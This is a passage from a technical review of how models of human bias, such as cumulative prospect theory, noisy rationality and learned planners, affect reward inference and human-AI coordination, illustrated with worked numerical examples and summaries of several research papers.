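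It is not very surprising that an agent designed to recognise risk attitudes did better than one that ignores them, since the simulated partners had such attitudes. Smith and Zhang suggest that the method will work in the real world, but this depends on whether CPT describes people's errors closely enough for the agent to recognise them. The later studies with people gave only weak support for the idea that it does.

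*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) adds another unknown, how deeply each person reasons about the other. In its example, two people cross a room to separate doors and must avoid colliding. Each has a risk attitude of the kind CPT describes and reasons about the other only to a limited depth. The aim is to recover both people's rewards, risk parameters and depth of reasoning from their movements.

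A bias can help when other people are involved. Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021), in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, combine CPT with limited reasoning about others in a theoretical model, and find that optimism and planning ahead significantly increase cooperation. A small example shows how optimism can do this. Two people each earn 4 points if both join a project, a person who joins alone earns nothing, and a person who stays out earns 3. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will join, joining is worth 2.4 points, so both stay out. An optimist with q = 0.25 in the earlier formula inflates the 60% to 80%, so joining seems worth 3.2 points. Two such optimists both join and earn 4 points each, while two accurate people would earn 3 each.

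When players' interests conflict, their attitudes to risk can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing her own. In many games, such as a penalty kick in football, the only equilibrium requires the players to randomise. A player who maximises expected utility is willing to do so, because if two actions are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good. Under CPT, a mixture can be worse than either action. With the median parameters, a certain $37.40 and an even chance of $100 both have a value of 24.2, but tossing a coin to decide between them has a value of 23.4. A player with these preferences would rather pick either option outright, and if no player is willing to randomise, there may be no equilibrium.

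Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, get around this with an equilibrium in beliefs, a concept from a dissertation by Leclerc. Each player is uncertain about what the other will do, and nobody has to randomise on purpose. They ran repeated games with two players and two actions each, using three kinds of simulated player:

- a learning AI agent that maximises expected reward
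- a "human" with CPT preferences who knows all the payoffs from the start
- a "human" with CPT preferences who has to learn the payoffs by playing

In a repeated game, a payoff of 2 points is always a gain if the reference point stays at zero. But if the reference point follows past payoffs, a player used to 3 points treats 2 as a loss, with a value of −2.25 under the median parameters, so her behaviour can change even though the game has not. Waldner and colleagues tried several rules for the reference point. Some combinations of players behaved almost like ordinary reward-maximisers, while others showed anomalies, some predicted by theorists and some unexpected. No people took part, so Waldner and colleagues offer the work as an early framework for analysis and say that it does not aim to predict how humans and AI systems will behave.

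### Consistent errors without a name

Every model in this section so far requires the modeller to have already identified the bias and found a formula for it. Many consistent errors have no formula, such as taking the longer way to work every day out of habit or always reaching for the wrong drawer.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes the noisy rational model more flexible by replacing the single β with a function β(s), so a person can be reliable in some situations and erratic in others. But unless β(s) can be negative, the one-half bound still holds in every situation, so the model can't describe a person who usually takes the longer way.

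Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, change what the person draws at random. Over several steps, the noisy rational model gives each path a probability that grows with its total reward:

P(path) ∝ exp(β × total reward of the path)

Under this model, what a person did before has no bearing on what she does next in a given situation. Each error is a fresh draw. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same formula to policies. A policy is a person's complete rule for how likely she is to take each action in each situation:

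P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person draws one policy and keeps it for the whole episode, so she repeats her errors. An observer doesn't know which policy she drew, but each action makes some policies more plausible and others less.

In their example, a person can take one of three routes to work, and route B is the best. She takes route A for four days. If the observer already knows what she wants, the noisy rational model still predicts route B on the fifth day, while their model predicts route A.

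A simplified version with two routes shows the size of the effect. Suppose 10% of people have a policy of taking route A and 90% a policy of taking route B, and everyone follows their policy on 95% of days. The chance that a randomly chosen person takes route A on the first day is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14%. A noisy rational model fitted to the same population would also predict 14%, and its prediction would stay the same whichever route the person took. The policy model's prediction rises to 66% after one day on route A and to 95% after four. The two models give the same probabilities for any single day considered alone, but five days in a row on route A are about 1,400 times as probable under the policy model.

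A real task has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a situation and a short list of random numbers and returns the probability of each action. Each list of numbers defines one policy. They train the network to produce policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated episodes to predict the next action from the previous ones. The method needs no data from people, provided the reward is known.

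They tested the method on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the noisy rational model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's recorded games, although it learned only from the current episode, which lasted less than three minutes. This is good evidence that people's errors in such a task are consistent, and that a model can learn them quickly without a theory of their causes.

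The evidence that this helps a robot cooperate is weaker. Laidlaw and Dragan trained robot partners with each model and paired them with a simulated player that imitated human recordings. Robots trained with the new model did consistently better than those trained with the noisy rational one. But robots that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not. If the advantage came from adapting to each player's habits, memory should have helped. The researchers suggest that policies with memory may be harder to train. Alternatively, practising with a wide variety of partners may have been enough to produce the advantage.

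The model also assumes that people are fairly close to optimal, and it can predict an error only after one appears in its data. Before Ruth builds her first tower, the model gives more probability to building the unstable one, because that policy earns more points, unless the modeller's starting weights already favour the stable tower. It would therefore have mispredicted the 84% of online participants who chose the stable tower, since each of them chose only once. With Ruth, it would soon predict stable towers at a prize of 105. But the exact version of the model treats separate one-step choices as independent, so even a hundred of those towers would not change its prediction for a prize of 200. A model with risk parameters does make a new prediction when the prize changes, though that prediction can be wrong.

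## What is inferred when the wrong kind of error is assumed

A robot with a wrong model of how a person chooses may mispredict her next move, but it can correct itself as soon as she moves. If it uses the same model to infer what she wants, the mistake becomes part of the inferred reward. The robot then carries the mistake into other tasks, where it may go unnoticed.

Suppose a robot watches many people choose between the two towers, and three in four take the certain 20 points. The robot takes those 20 points at face value and knows that the unstable tower stands one time in five. It has to work out how much a standing unstable tower is worth to the builders. With the noisy rational model and β = 0.1, it solves

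ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 0.1 × (20 − 0.2 × prize)

The left side is 1.10, so the unstable tower must be worth 11 points less than the stable one. The inferred prize is therefore about 45 points instead of 105, and with that value the model reproduces the builders' choices exactly.

Now an engineer improves the unstable tower so that it stands 30% of the time. Its expected reward rises to 31.5 points, but the robot calculates 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 and still recommends the stable tower. It would keep doing so until the unstable tower stood 44% of the time. The robot has mistaken the builders' bias against gambling for a weak desire for the prize.

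The robot would be wrong about them even if their caution is a preference and some of them would refuse the improved tower too. It predicts that 82% of them would choose a certain 60 points over an unstable tower that never falls and pays 105. No attitude to risk could explain that choice, because it involves no risk.

The size of the distortion depends on the β that the robot assumes:

| Assumed β | Inferred prize | Value if the tower stands 30% of the time | Chance of standing at which the robot starts to recommend it |
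|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 13.5 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 73 | 21.8 | 28% |
| 1 | 95 | 28.4 | 21% |
| (true prize) | 105 | 31.5 | 19% |

A learner that assumes a low β must infer a larger difference in reward to explain the same lopsided choices. Ghosal and colleagues' advice to err towards a low β therefore makes this distortion worse once the learner has plenty of data.

### Worse than not watching at all

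Chan and colleagues measured such mistakes with their simulated people, whose true rewards they knew. They generated 20 small random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried a reward with four possible values, which makes 64 possible reward functions. A learner inferred the reward function from a path of 3, 15 or 30 steps, applying Bayes' rule exactly so that approximations could not affect the result.

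The learner's score was its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that ignores the path and considers all 64 possibilities equally likely scores ln 64, or 4.16.

The learner's score varied only moderately from one bias to another when it knew the person's bias. Wrongly assuming a noisy rational person with β = 10 hurt its performance much more than a change of bias did, and could make it do worse than a learner that ignored the path. Using the wrong model also made inference much worse in a simulated driving task.

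Evidence can leave a learner worse off than no evidence, as also happened to the robot that watched a points-seeker build 20 towers. With β = 1, the robot ended up giving the truth a probability of 0.2%, for a log loss of 6.3, whereas its initial 50% would have given a log loss of 0.69.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this on a slippery grid with two rewards, one near the bottom and one near the top. A person who looks only four steps ahead goes to the bottom reward because her plans don't extend to the top one. A learner that models her as noisily rational assumes that she considered both and concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, even though her walk contains no information about the top reward.

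Log loss has no upper limit, so it heavily penalizes a learner for being confident and wrong, and a β as high as 10 makes that more likely. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a learner with a fitted β would have done worse than its starting guess, or that a robot would have acted worse after watching than before.

An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed a noisy rational person. Even a learner that confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed horizon, inferred rewards significantly better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This makes sense because both models of short-sightedness allow for a person who passes up a large, distant reward, so a learner using either one doesn't have to infer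 that she doesn't want it.

### What a bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues found that every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which a learner with the correct model learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With paths of 30 steps, strong optimists were the most informative. People with the illusion-of-control formula at n = 0.1, who act as if all possible outcomes were almost equally likely, ranked second, and noisy rational people with β = 10 ranked third.

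A robot can learn about a person's reward from her behaviour only if she would have behaved differently under another reward. A perfectly rational builder builds the unstable tower whenever its prize is worth more than 100 points to her, so the robot can infer only that the prize is worth more than that. A noisily rational builder chooses the tower more often the more she values the prize, so the robot can also infer how much she values it from how often she chooses it.

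Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose one action is worth 1, 2 or 3 points and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so their choices don't show which value it has. A noisy rational person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on its value, so an observer who sees enough choices can identify the value. But the observer has to know β, because a higher β and a higher value have the same effect on the choices.

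The driving task shows how short-sightedness can have the same effect. A simulated driver wants to travel at a speed of 1.2 and merge into a lane where two cars are travelling at 0.8. The four possible rewards differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake the front car if speed matters enough.

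| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the reward (nats) | Similarity of estimated and true reward | Performance when driving by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Knowing for certain which of the four rewards applied would provide ln 4, or 1.386 nats, of information. The shortest horizon provides about half of that, roughly as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the longest provides almost none.

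The last two columns come from a different method, which produces a single estimate of the reward. A similarity of 1 means that the estimate gives the driver's concerns the right relative weights, and a performance of 1 means that the drive based on it is as good as possible. Chan and colleagues tested this method with only one true reward and started its search from the correct answer, so the figures probably overstate how well it works. Even so, the estimate from the longest horizon was poor, though the drive based on it went fairly well. As with the towers, a badly wrong reward can go unnoticed until the situation changes.

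In all these tests, the learner was given the simulated person's exact bias. The results are therefore an upper limit on what a learner can infer from biased behavior, and one that has to guess the bias will infer less. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Someone who did so deliberately would be choosing actions in order to communicate.

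### Why loss aversion was the exception

Chan and colleagues don't explain why loss aversion never helped, but their formula may be the reason. It replaces each reward with a logarithm and assumes the person otherwise plans perfectly. The logarithm brings rewards closer together (1 and 4 become 0.69 and 1.61), so differences between what people want have less effect on what they do.

The formula also multiplies losses by a constant, but in the grid the only loss is a penalty of 10 for falling into a hole, which is the same under every possible reward. Stronger loss aversion makes everyone keep further away from the hole, whatever they want, so it does little to help the learner tell the possible rewards apart. If the possible rewards had differed in the size of the losses, loss aversion might have been more informative. The test also left out probability weighting, so it provides little evidence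 about people who choose as CPT describes.

### Which mistakes are harmless

The simulations cover a few biases at a few strengths. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyze mathematically which errors in a human policy model do no harm. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining mistake comes from the model. The stricter of their two standards of success requires the inferred reward to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. The weaker one requires only that the two rewards agree about which policies are best.

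For a learner that uses the noisy rational model, the results are:

| How the model differs from the person | What the learner still gets right |
|---|---|
| Wrong β | The ranking of all policies |
| Wrong choice probabilities, but the best action is still the most likely one in every situation | The best policies |
| Wrong discount factor | Neither, in general |
| Wrong probabilities for what an action leads to | Neither, in general |

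A learner that assumes perfect rationality has no margin for error, so the guarantee fails if a person's choices depart from its model at all. This is a good reason to prefer the noisy rational model even for people who rarely make mistakes.

The second row shows what goes wrong with the towers, where the best action for someone seeking points was not the most likely one. This is the one-half bound applied to inference. A noisy rational learner with enough data can still identify what people like best if a bias only makes them choose the better option less often, but it infers the opposite preference if the bias changes which option most of them choose.

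Skalse and Abate's guarantee that a wrong β is harmless, given in the first row, applies only to the environment in which the learner watched the person. In the opening example, inferred prizes of 45 and 95 both put the stable tower first at the original odds. They give different rankings only once the odds change, which is why the choice of β decided whether the robot recommended the improved tower. Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the standard models can guarantee the right answer when the odds or the discount factor change, even if the model describes the person perfectly.

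Suppose Ann values an unstable tower at 105 points if it stands and 0 if it collapses. Bea loves a crash and finds a standing tower dull, so she values a collapse at 31 points and a standing tower at -19. At a 20% chance of standing, the tower is worth 21 points to both of them, and they choose it equally often. At 30%, it is worth 31.5 points to Ann and only 16 to Bea. A robot that has watched them choose only at 20% can't tell which of them would want the tower with the better odds of standing.

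The same ambiguity makes a wrong belief about the odds harmful. If the tower stands 20% of the time and the robot believes it stands 30% of the time, Ann and Bea still behave identically, but the robot calculates that their rewards should lead them to opposite choices. Whatever it infers from their behavior will be wrong for at least one of them. A smaller error causes the same conflict, but only with a more extreme pair of people.

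This matters for risk attitudes because, in CPT, people act on decision weights. Someone who gives a 20% chance a weight of 0.26 chooses much as if the chance were higher. A learner that assumes she uses the true probability makes the kind of mistake in the table's last row, even if its own probabilities are correct.

### How far a small error can spread

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads us to infer a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give one discouraging answer and one hopeful one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

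In tasks with a continuous range of actions, a small error in the assumed model of a person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the reward inferred for her. For any assumed model and any set of observations, Hong and colleagues construct an imaginary person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

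In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether she likes low or high numbers. She likes low numbers but is strongly attracted to a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that she hardly ever picks a number from it, so her behaviour almost matches the model. But when the learner sees her pick 1, it concludes that she likes high numbers.

The proof starts with the observations and then defines a hypothetical person whose quirks fall exactly where those observations are. Such a person would almost never produce data like those in the proof. Hong and colleagues accept that the case is contrived and unlikely to occur in practice.

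The hopeful answer requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Take the logarithm of the probability of an action and plot it against the reward parameter. The condition requires a curve that bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an action has started to become less attractive as the parameter grows, it may not become attractive again. If this holds for both the person and the model, then on average

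squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between person and model

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler measure used earlier, calculated under the true reward and averaged over the situations the person actually meets.

Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to this mild-sounding condition. On a grid of nine squares, moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. A person who sensibly moves up in both ranges violates the condition.

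Even where the condition holds, the bound may not help much, because everything depends on c. For the towers, c can be calculated over the range between the inferred prize and the true one:

| Assumed β | Divergence at the true prize | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.157 nats | 65 points | 60 points |
| 1 | 0.501 nats | 12 points | 10 points |

At β = 0.1, the model is closer to people's behaviour but leads to a much larger error in the inferred reward. When β is low, choices hardly change with the prize, so c is tiny and even a small misfit in behaviour corresponds to a large shift in the prize. A designer who chose β by comparing the two divergences would pick the value that is worse for inference.

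The bound also applies to the squared error, so reducing a model's divergence to a hundredth only reduces the bound on the error itself to a tenth.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about the effects of actions. Both bounds grow in proportion to the size of the bias, but they are so loose that the experiments are better evidence than the formulas. In their grid task, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound for false beliefs is 100,000 nats for each unit of error in the probabilities.

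In the grid task, simulated people chose between a modest reward nearby and a larger one beyond some lava. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about later rewards. Hong and colleagues also used a video game in which a pilot must land a spacecraft, and the learner infers the landing pad's position from the flight. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines, and others had not finished training. In every test, when the divergence was small, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

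The last test used recordings of ten real people playing the landing game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated its behavior as the true human behavior. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this network with a near-optimal pilot. As the share of the human network rose, the error in the inferred position fell, with no sudden failures.

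This result is encouraging, but the test is easier than the real problem. The learner's models moved in a straight line towards the correct answer because they were made by mixing it in. A researcher who improves a model of human behaviour may fix one error and uncover another, as happened with Milli and Dragan's nine observations. The reward was also a single number, and even a pilot who flies badly towards the left reveals that the pad is on the left.

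### How to measure a wrong reward

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. The squared error can be huge when a learner doubles every reward, even though this leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but it is tiny when the learner infers that she slightly dislikes something she slightly likes. They also criticise the assumption that only one reward fits the data best, which rarely holds outside a simulation, and point out that Hong and colleagues leave open how often strong log-concavity holds.

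Their own measure compares how two rewards rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. By this measure, assuming a wrong discount factor or wrong probabilities can lead to an error of 0.5 or more, however small the difference from the true values.

Suppose a person discounts by 0.9 per step, and compare her reward with a second one that adds a 900-point bonus for taking a detour and a 1,000-point penalty one step later. The bonus and penalty cancel for her, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so she behaves the same way under either reward. A learner that assumes 0.89 values the penalty at only 890 points, so under the second reward the detour gains 10 points. If the direct route was better by less than that, the learner's best route depends on which reward it uses, and the person's behaviour can't show which one is right.

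But moving the comparison by 10 points took a bonus and a charge of around 1,000 points. A smaller error in the discount factor would require even larger amounts. Few people have wants like that, and a learner whose prior gives them a low probability will usually avoid the mistake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, in which a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. In the 2022 paper, they note that if only one step in a task carries a reward, a wrong discount factor does not affect which policies are best.

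A similar caution applies to their result about small errors in behaviour. They prove that the noisy rational model, like any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, can't guarantee a good inference if the observed behaviour contains even a small error. The proof uses a person who barely cares about the outcome. Her behaviour is close to random whether she slightly likes or slightly dislikes something, so a small error can make a like look like a dislike, or the reverse.

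*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer paper that brings this work together, concedes that rewards so close to zero are unlikely. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward may be nearly the same for everything a person could do. In either case she has little at stake, but the measure used in this work counts a reversed ranking as a total failure, even if acting on it would leave her almost no worse off.

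Hong and colleagues show that errors can stay small when behaviour responds steadily to the reward, which is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that this is not guaranteed for every reward a person might have. The biases that Chan and colleagues simulated were often large, and they produced serious errors even with ordinary rewards. The risk attitude in the tower task was also a large bias, since it reversed the majority's choice.

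### When the simpler learner wins

If ignoring a risk attitude distorts the inferred reward, a learner could estimate the attitude and the reward together. Tung and colleagues tested this in simulated robot navigation, where collisions are rare but serious. The robot moves through crowds of pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. It has seven possible moves, such as stopping or turning left, and the researchers simulated each move 50 times per scene to see its possible outcomes.

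A simulated teacher then compared pairs of moves. The teacher's true reward depended on the robot's distance from pedestrians, how far it made them deviate, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. Tung and colleagues used three teachers. One maximised expected utility, one followed CPT with parameters based on the 1992 medians, and one followed CPT with a stronger bias (λ = 3 and γ = 0.5).

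Two learners inferred the reward from these comparisons. The simpler one assumed expected utility, with no distortion of rewards or probabilities. The other assumed CPT and estimated its parameters along with the reward. Both used the Bradley-Terry formula for random error, so they differed only in how they treated risk. Tung and colleagues then measured how much value each learner's chosen move lost in new scenes, compared with the move the teacher would have chosen.

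The CPT learner did substantially better with both CPT teachers. Its losses fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the simpler learner's stayed higher. Tung and colleagues suggest that the simpler learner fit the teacher's caution by distorting its estimate of the reward, as the tower robot did.

When the teacher maximised expected utility, the simpler learner did better than the CPT learner. The CPT learner could have matched it, since CPT reduces to expected utility when α, λ and γ are all 1. But it had to estimate these values from the data, and until then it could attribute random variation in the teacher's answers to a risk attitude.

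The error caused by unnecessary parameters should shrink as comparisons accumulate, but the error caused by leaving a bias out of the model remains. A robot that gets only a few answers from each person may therefore do better with the simpler model if the person's bias is mild. The case for including the bias is stronger if the robot will learn from thousands of answers, or if rare accidents matter a great deal.

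The score measures how well the CPT learner's choices match the teacher's, including the cautious ones, so it doesn't show whether the learner recovered what the teacher wants. A learner could make the same choices while attributing her fear of collisions partly to the wrong cause. Comparing the inferred weights on the five concerns directly with the true ones would be a better test.

The results are also preliminary, with five runs per condition and no human participants. The CPT teachers used the same formula that the CPT learner assumed, apart from the exact parameters, so the learner always had the right type of bias available. With real people, both learners would have the wrong model, and Tung and colleagues leave to future work which one would do better.

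## Learning a person's biases from data

The CPT learner in the navigation test did well because its designers had built in the right type of bias. But nobody has a complete list of a real person's biases, so an obvious alternative is to have a machine infer from her behaviour both what she wants and what her biases are.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses the example of a graduate student to explain why biases are hard to learn from behavior. She starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses it. An observer who knows about the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, will conclude that she wanted to finish on time. Another observer might suppose that she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later than she did, or that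 she cares too much about immediate rewards and finds long nights of writing rewarding. A machine that acted on this last explanation might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone can't settle such disputes. Their argument has four premises:

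1. A person's behaviour is whatever her planner produces from her reward.
2. The observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and how the world would respond.
3. Any rule that turns each possible reward into some behaviour counts as a planner.
4. The observer has no grounds for rejecting a planner and a reward that together produce her behaviour.

The observer therefore cannot rule out any reward, because every reward can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. The student may have wanted to meet the deadline, to miss it, or to do something unrelated.

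This problem is worse than the one with Ann and Bea, who valued collapsing towers differently but made the same choice at one set of odds. The robot knew how they planned, so it could have told them apart by watching them at other odds. Here more watching doesn't help, because the second premise already assumes that the observer sees what the person does in every possible situation.

A robot that acts on such an inference can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and others, which shows that whatever the robot does, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose the robot must choose between two towers, each of which could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person. It may lose 2 points compared with the best choice if it commits to one tower, and may still lose 1 point on average if it tosses a coin. A reviewer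 for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, thought this part added little to the earlier theorem and recommended putting more emphasis on the paper's result about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not help

The third premise admits absurd planners, and scientists usually get rid of absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a full description of something. By this measure, three absurd explanations of the student are among the simplest available:

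| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to do exactly what she did |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hated every step and took it for that reason |

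The proof has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits can reproduce her behaviour, by running its planner on its reward. This takes only a few extra lines of program, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines also turn a description of her behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table.
3. All three are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible explanation.

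An absurd explanation of a person's behavior can reuse the predictions of a sensible one. Suppose the most compact account of the student's month is that she wanted to meet the deadline and halves her estimates of how long things take. The reflex explanation can use that same account to predict what she will do next, and then add that she wanted none of it. The sensible account is therefore at most a few lines shorter.

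Simplicity also doesn't help us decide whether she wanted to succeed or fail. If one explanation fits her behaviour, so does another in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the signs again before planning. The second program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This suggests that an account of a person's errors involves judgments that nobody can infer from her behaviour.

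Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even a near tie would prevent a learner from reliably identifying the true explanation by its simplicity. The proof does depend on the programming language. In a language that abbreviates the true explanation to a single character, the true explanation is the shortest. They therefore assume a reasonable language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". This objection is sound, but it doesn't help a learner, because a designer would already have to know the true explanation to choose a language that favours it.

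People often agree about what someone else wants and where she has gone wrong, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer must start with these assumptions because she can't learn them from any amount of behaviour.

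### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested what a learner gains from assumptions of this kind. They started by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so that a student who underestimates one paper will underestimate the next. This isn't enough, because someone who always reverses her reward before planning is just as consistent. They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

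- The observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. If the student wanted to submit her last five papers on time and was late with all of them, her errors in those cases show how she plans.
- The person is close to optimal. This rules out a student who is brilliant at failing.

Their learner represented the planner as a neural network whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. The network takes a map and a reward, and returns the probability of each move. Training can adjust the network until its moves match a person's, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward.

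The tests used randomly generated 14-by-14 grids. On each grid, seven squares carried a reward or penalty, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Twelve simulated people showed the learner how they would move. Six made no random errors: one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated, like Alice and Beth), one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where a move would lead, and one was underconfident. The other six planned in the same ways, but with random errors added.

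When given the rewards for 7,000 grids, the learner trained its network on those grids and then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. When given no rewards, it first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour on 8,000 grids. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational person, without adapting it to the real one. They also tried replacing the network with an exact planner, which calculated nearly optimal moves directly.

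The score is the share of the best possible reward that someone would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred reward. These are averages of the published results:

| Learner | People without random error | People with random error | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes a noisy rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
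| Network, learns from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes a nearly optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helps, but that replacing an exact planner with a network lowers the score by more than the learning raises it. They base this on the optimal person, for whom the exact planner scored 98.1% and the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. The table supports their conclusion for all six people without random error. Five of the six were biased, and although the exact planner did not model their biases, it still scored higher with each of them than the network that learned from known rewards.

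The result reversed for people who also made random errors. The networks that learned did far better overall, and the exact planner scored below 10% with two of the six. So learning did worse than exact planning only when people made no random errors, and real people always make some. A fairer test would have included an exact planner that allows for random error.

In the full results, the benefit came from the two hyperbolic discounters with random error. For each of them, the network that used known rewards beat the one that assumed noisy rationality by over 20 percentage points. For the other four people with random error, the two networks were level on average. Among people without random error, learning the planner was no better than assuming the person was optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that this assumption works because such people usually end up on the best square, so a learner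 only has to notice where they end up.

The near-optimal start was essential. Without it, using the learner's inferred rewards produced 2.6% of the best possible score, which is consistent with the argument about reversed signs.

The experiment shows that a learner can discover some biases without being told about them, if its assumptions rule out absurd planners. But the learner needed thousands of complete records of what a simulated person would do on every square. No real person supplies that much data, and real people's biases probably vary more from task to task than the simulated ones did.

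### Learning a risk attitude when the reward is known

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) takes the assumption of known rewards furthest. The observer knows the reward in every task and infers only the person's risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the person maximises the average of U(total), where total is the sum of her rewards over a whole episode and U is an increasing utility function.

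Under this model, a person's earlier winnings can affect her next choice. In their example, she can take €50 for certain or gamble on €150. They expect that most people would take the €50 if they had won nothing so far, but might gamble if they had already won €1,000. As an illustration, if the gamble pays off 40% of the time and utility U is the square root of total winnings, a person starting from nothing gets a utility of 7.1 from the certain €50 and an expected utility of 4.9 from the gamble. Starting from €1,000, she gets 32.40 from the certain sum and 32.54 from the gamble, so she gambles.

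A model based only on a person's present options can't describe how past winnings change her choices. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step task with money at each step, and ten people's answers depended on past winnings. The questions specified the winnings each time, which may have encouraged people to take them into account.

Even with the reward known, watching one task is not enough. Suppose Ruth values points by some function U, and set the scale so that U(0) = 0 and U(105) = 105. She takes 20 points over a 20% chance of 105, so U(20) must be at least 0.2 × 105 = 21. Any value from 21 to just under 105 fits, and the choice among them matters for each use that Lazzati and Metelli consider:

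- **Prediction.** If the unstable tower improves to a 30% chance of standing, it is worth 31.5 to her. She switches to it if U(20) is 25 and keeps the stable tower if U(20) is 80.
- **Imitation.** Suppose a robot builds the unstable tower for her at the original odds. She loses 0.1 if U(20) is 21.1, but 59 if it is 80.
- **Assessment.** The same stable tower is worth 21.1 to her in one case and 80 in the other, so an observer can't tell how well she is doing.

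Observing her in more tasks narrows the range. If an experimenter varies the odds and finds her indifferent when the unstable tower stands 40% of the time, then U(20) is 0.4 × 105 = 42. Repeating this for other sure amounts traces out the whole curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that, in tasks with at least three situations, two actions and two steps, the utility function is unique if the observer knows every optimal policy for all possible rewards and odds.

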